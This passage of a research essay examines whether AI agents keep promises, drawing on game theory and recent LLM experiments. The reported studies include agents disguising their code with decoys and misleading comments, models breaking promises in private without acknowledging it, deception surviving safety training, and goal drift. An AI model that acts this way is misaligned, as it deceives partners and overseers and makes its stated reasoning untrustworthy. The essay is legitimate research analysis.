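The agents can reduce these drawbacks by agreeing beforehand on when the commitment will end. Schelling explains that a promise is a commitment to the other party in the bargain, whereas his earlier examples, such as the bet on the house, work only if the other party cannot cancel the commitment. A device that always lets the other party cancel is therefore useless for threats, because the target would cancel at once. It does little harm to a promise, because the recipient will release the promisor only if the recipient benefits or if someone deceives or pressures it.

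Suppose the second agent comes to hate the work so much that returning the help would leave it with −4. It would pay up to 9 to be released, and the first agent would accept anything above 3. Both would gain from a payment of 4, but the first agent might demand 8. They could avoid this bargaining by fixing the fee at 4 when they make the agreement. The second agent would then leave more often, including when keeping the benefit came to be worth 8 and it preferred 8 − 4 to the 3 it would get by returning the help. Performance would become less reliable, but the first agent would get 4 instead of 3 each time the second left, provided that a third party already held the fee.

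The first agent loses more when the second is released without payment. Suppose an arbitrator excuses the second agent if an accident prevents it from performing. An agent that has stopped caring will invent an accident. If there is a 40% chance that the second agent stops caring, and the arbitrator believes a false excuse a quarter of the time, the first agent loses its return in 10% of exchanges, an average loss of 0.3 per exchange. If accidents happen 5% of the time and the deposit is 20, the excuse saves the second agent an average of about 1 per exchange. Both could gain from the excuse if the second agent paid extra for it. Schelling warned that any loophole the other side can see makes a threat less credible, and the same is true of a promise.

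An agent that has reasoned its way to new preferences may ask the arbitrator to consider its reasons, for example that the agreement would harm somebody. An agent whose preferences were changed by retraining could offer equally fluent reasons, so the arbitrator would need to judge such reasons by standards that both sides accepted when they made the agreement, not by how sincerely the agent believes them.

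A notice period can separate some passing changes from lasting ones. If the farmer who would go to the fair on day 10 must give three days' notice to withdraw, he has to decide by day 7. At that point keeping the promise is worth 1.67 to him and breaking it is worth 1.5, so he doesn't withdraw. He could still have withdrawn if he had learned by then that the agreement was a mistake. Notice gives much less protection against retraining, because a retrained agent may want to withdraw just as much after three days as it did at first.

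## What do studies of present AI agents show?

Large language models can read code, write programs and make promises in ordinary language, so researchers can now test parts of the theory on working agents. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a setup close to Tennenholtz's program game. They tested whether models can tell from a program's code that it will cooperate, and then had models write programs that could read each other's code.

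### Predicting cooperation from code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

A model might recognise a famous strategy by its name without following the code, so the researchers made a "masked" version with the comments removed and the strategies' names replaced. In an "obfuscated" version, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct predictions for some of the twelve models.

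| Model | Original code | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they did almost as well without meaningful names. They made more mistakes on the 85 programs that use chance than on the other 154.

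The value of 88% accuracy to the first agent in a sequential exchange depends on how common cooperative programs are. Suppose the model is wrong 12% of the time about programs of either kind. If half of all programs return help, a program that the model classifies as cooperative will return it 88% of the time, and helping is worth 2.64 on average. If only one program in twenty returns help, that figure falls to 28% and helping is worth 0.84, so the first agent should decline even when the model classifies the program as cooperative. The people who wrote these 239 programs also weren't trying to fool a reader, whereas a dishonest partner would be.

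### Programs that models write for each other

In the second experiment, two agents played ten "meta-rounds". In each one, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of a game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times for each pairing, using the model Kimi-K2 for all the agents. They gave the agents one of three objectives:

- Payoff maximizers tried to get the highest score they could.
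- Cooperative agents also wanted a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent.
- Deceptive agents could mislead the opponent wherever this helped, including through the way their code looked.

The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the cap payoffs and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour.

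When an agent wrote its program, it could see only the program its opponent had used in the previous meta-round. The agent's information could therefore be out of date, since the opponent might be rewriting that program at the same moment. However, the agent's finished program received the opponent's current code when it ran, so it could check what it was facing.

The programs made little use of this advantage. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how much each program's decisions depended on the opponent's code, and found that this dependence was highest in the first meta-round and then dropped sharply. The agents still reacted to each other when writing their programs. GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of the programs from later meta-rounds as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The agents had largely stopped checking current code and relied on old code and the record of play.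 In a repeated game, a program can make up for this by responding to what the opponent does, but the agent that goes first in a single exchange would have no later round in which to respond.

One deceptive agent in the Coin Game shows why relying on another agent's code is risky, because the code may be disguised or may change after it is read. The agent noticed that its opponent's last program always headed for a predictable coin, so it planned a program that would predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also planned to include a decoy function and comments describing the program as a slightly improved simple rule. The finished program had neither, but its bland names revealed little. It also did not read the opponent's current code, so if the opponent had changed how it chose coins, the program would have kept predicting the old program's moves.

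Deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the payoff maximizers moderately exploited cooperative agents. Agents of every type generally did best when paired with cooperative agents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate populations in which successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mixture. They suggest that cooperation did better in this game because tit for tat is easy to program.

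They also asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with programs whose code looks similar, even if it isn't identical. In ten pairings of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, although neither author had seen the other's code beforehand. This approach looks much less fragile than Tennenholtz's, which requires exact copies. But the instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so some of the cooperation may have had nothing to do with comparing code.

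Newer work extends these experiments without replicating them. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, models repeatedly improve a program using the results of play and tests of whether the code runs, but the opponent's code stays fixed at each step.

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code and the three best finishers ignored it and played at random. In his own game, each player has a short strategy written in prose instead of code. One player, the decider, either shares a sum equally or keeps it all. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both strategies and applies the decider's.

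In a tournament of nine strategies, all seven that took the other player's text into account scored higher than "always share" and "always take". The only strategy that shared with "always take" was "always share". No player could depart from the text others had read, because the judging model applied that text. Glass's result therefore supports conditional cooperation when strategies are visible and can't change.

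### Cooperating with a similar agent

An agent may not need to read another's program if it knows how similar the two agents are. In 2023, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied agents that see only a number measuring how much their policies differ, and assumed that the number was reliable. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave language models a similarity score and also examined where such a score could come from.

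Suppose Rose knows that Bill usually decides as she does. If she keeps her cap, that is evidence that he will keep his. Evidential decision theory counts this as a reason for her to hand hers over, but causal decision theory doesn't, because her choice has no effect on his.

Kundu and colleagues turn the evidential reasoning into a condition for equilibrium. Let *b* be the probability that Bill would change his plan in the same way if Rose changed hers. If both plan to swap and Rose decides to keep her cap, she gets 1 with probability *b* and 5 otherwise, or 5 − 4*b* on average. Swapping gives her 3, so it is better when *b* is above one half. The chance of detection had to pass the same threshold when Rose was translucent and certain that Bill meant to cooperate, but here Bill doesn't have to observe anything.

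The experiment gave nine models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and collected ten answers for each score. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With one, the models behaved very differently from each other:

- Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%.
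- GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but went back to defecting at higher scores.
- GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

The models paid little attention to what the score measured. When Kundu and colleagues told the models the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as meaningless. Even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A dishonest partner could exploit this by quoting an irrelevant score.

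When models saw scores from real comparisons, their cooperation depended heavily on the questions used. They cooperated enough to get about 72% of the possible gain when the score showed how often they agreed on moral choices, but defected almost every time when it came from a difficult test of expert knowledge. Models also tended to judge themselves similar to others whose explanations they had read, even when their answers on the knowledge test often differed.

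A high similarity score gives the second agent in a sequential exchange much less reason to do its part. It has already seen the first agent help, so its choice is no longer evidence about what the first will do. Retraining either agent could also make an old score wrong. Kundu and colleagues leave sequential games and changing similarity to future research.

### Can others rely on a model's written reasoning?

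Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to show their intentions directly. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a promise to keep in a one-shot game, told them what the other players had promised, and let them choose privately. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios.

GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises and scored how clearly each model recognised that it was breaking its promise. For most models, the reasoning behind a broken promise usually didn't acknowledge the breach, so an inspector searching it for an admitted intention to cheat would have missed most of these cases. However, the experimenters had chosen the promises, and a model may treat a promise as less binding if it didn't make the promise itself.

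A companion study by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *When Agents Lie*, let the models make their own promises. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. When an agent broke its promise, the researchers could check whether its private plan had already described the breach.

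In the games with the most broken promises, GPT-5.2 had planned more than 90% of its breaches in advance. One was the Diner's Dilemma, in which players split a restaurant bill equally and are tempted to order expensive food. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its announcements in that game. But in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to bear a cost or everyone loses, it had planned only 4.5% of its breaches in advance. Most of its plans in that game were honest, and it deviated only after hearing the other players' announcements.

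A plan can predict an action without causing it. The same hidden process might produce both, or the model might write a plausible plan that has little effect on what it does. Shi and colleagues warn that the private plans may not reflect the model's actual processing. To test whether a plan influences the action, researchers would have to alter the plan and see whether the action changes.

The first agent does not need to know the cause as long as the prediction is reliable. These results suggest that reliability in one game is weak evidence of reliability in another. The agents' plans were also hidden from the other players, whereas an agent that expects its partners to read its plan has a reason to write a reassuring one.

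### Promises that fail for other reasons

Some promises fail even though the agent's preferences don't change. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that a model could never have kept because of how its operator set it up. For example, an agent that retains nothing between conversations might promise to remember a request. Its intention could look sincere, so someone inspecting its reasoning would also have to check its memory and tools.

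Agents may also let the wrong person cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tests this in group chats where an agent has promised something to one participant. Without a policy on handling cancellations, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs after another participant of equal rank cancelled it, and gpt-6.1-sol did so in 83%. They mostly didn't ask the person they had made the promise to. When a manager cancelled it, the figures were 97% and 100%.

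Smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out 69% of its promises after the person owed them had directly cancelled them. Both mistakes are about what releases an agent from a promise, and an agent could make either while remaining just as committed to keeping its word.

### Goal drift and retraining

"Goal drift" is an agent's tendency to depart from the goal in its instructions over a long task. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues tested for this on tasks of more than 100,000 tokens and found some drift in every agent. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the work with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Each agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while messages from people in the simulation urged it to reduce emissions instead.

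Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but often failed to pursue it effectively. This is another reason not to equate a model's written goal with its behaviour.

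Reading an agent's instructions and testing it under pressure may therefore not be enough to secure an agreement, because a history it receives later can change what it does even when its weights and instructions stay the same.

In another test, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 steps and then rewrote its original instructions to favour low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers count the switch as a success because the agent followed its current instructions. But a partner that had made an agreement with the agent while it was pursuing profit might prefer that it not switch.

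These experiments measure how well an agent follows an instruction, not what it ultimately wants. Some of the drift probably came from misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini drifted substantially less when it was told explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. This suggests that the agent's beliefs about its task had changed, rather than its preferences.

To show that a preference had changed, researchers would need to remove the misleading history and see whether the new behaviour continued. They would also need to check for the new preference in other situations where it should matter. For example, an agent that had really stopped caring about profit should also care less about it outside the stock market.

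None of these studies tests an agent that is retrained after making an agreement and before carrying it out. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. Training therefore doesn't always produce the change its developer wants, which makes its effect on an agreement harder to predict. The experiments don't show whether the models' preferences persisted or only their behaviour.

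### Agreements between developers and AI systems

An AI system might do something for its developer now in return for a later reward. The system would then be the first agent in a sequential exchange, and the developer the second. The developer can inspect the system's weights and test the system in invented situations. But the developer also controls most of what the system sees, so a system that receives an offer may reasonably suspect that the offer is another test.

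*A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, published by the research organisation Forethought in May 2026, proposes a way for companies to make such offers believable. A company would choose special text markers and promise not to deceive its models in any statement placed between them. It would train its models to recognise the markers. It would also remove the markers from users' messages and allow only a few administrators to use them. A compliance officer would review every use and publish a report each quarter.

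The draft allows two exceptions. Data used in the first stage of training could contain false statements between the markers, so that models get an accurate picture of public discussion about them. The company could also test some models with false statements between the markers, if it had trained those models not to trust the markers.

Honest markers would show that the company meant its offer at the time, but they wouldn't prevent it from changing its mind. Forethought notes that the draft doesn't set out how a company could change the policy or how firmly it commits to each part, and recommends that any real policy do so. No law protects an AI system from fraud, so the system couldn't sue the company. Lukas Finnveden, who first proposed such policies in *Being honest with AIs*, thinks that appealing to people's moral intuitions would give them another reason to keep their promises, but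 new managers might not share those intuitions. A deposit held by an outside party would depend less on who was running the company.

The AI system may change as well. Suppose the company promises a reward that the system values, then retrains it to value something cheaper. If only the system's current wants count, the company can reduce what it owes by retraining the system. If the system still owes something, such as an honest account of its own goals, retraining may make it unwilling to give one. The company can avoid both problems by not retraining the system until both sides have done what they promised, but it would hardly want to commit to this if the system might turn out to be dangerous.

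Forethought's draft would have the company save the weights of every model it deploys, unless the model asks it not to, so that the company could compensate the model later. The company could also run the earlier model again and ask whether it releases the company from a promise, whereas the wife of Parfit's Russian nobleman couldn't ask the young man whether he released her from hers. The agreement would have to state that the earlier model's answer counts.

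It would also have to state what counts as the earlier model. Forethought leaves open whether the relevant individual is a set of weights, one running copy with a particular prompt, or a larger system made of many copies. If the model made the agreement during a long conversation, its weights alone might not restore the agent that agreed. For experiments that deceive a model, the company would therefore also keep the prompts and context under the draft. The draft states an intention on compensation but makes no firm commitment.

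### From inspection to performance

The studies cover different parts of the sequence that runs from inspection through agreement and a change of preference to performance.

| Study | What the agent or researcher can inspect | Agreement or promise | What changes before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | The opponent's code | None | Authors rewrite their programs |
| Glass | The other player's written strategy | None | Nothing |
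| Shi and colleagues, *When Agents Lie* | The private plan, seen only by researchers | A public announcement | The agent hears other announcements |
| Menon and colleagues | The agent's instructions and past actions | None | The agent meets pressure, a new history or new instructions |
| *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* | The conversation | A promise to one participant | Somebody cancels the promise |

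None of these studies follows one pair of agents through all four steps. Researchers could do so with a sequential exchange. In each pair, the first agent would read the second's code, instructions and reasoning, predict whether it would return help, and then help it. The researchers would then leave some of the second agents alone, give others arguments against returning help, and retrain the rest to weaken their preference for doing so. Finally, each second agent would choose whether to return the help.

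The researchers would also have to check that the agents still remembered and understood what they owed, or they might mistake forgetting for a change of preference. Comparing an agent's choices in unrelated situations before and after the intervention would help to show whether its preferences had changed or only its behaviour in this exchange.

Comparing the groups would then show how much the source of the change matters. If an observer can foresee changes that an agent reasons its way into, the first agents should predict more accurately for the group that hears arguments than for the retrained group, at least when they know which arguments their partners will hear. If they predict equally poorly for both groups, reading an agent's reasoning reveals less about its later preferences than the theory suggests.
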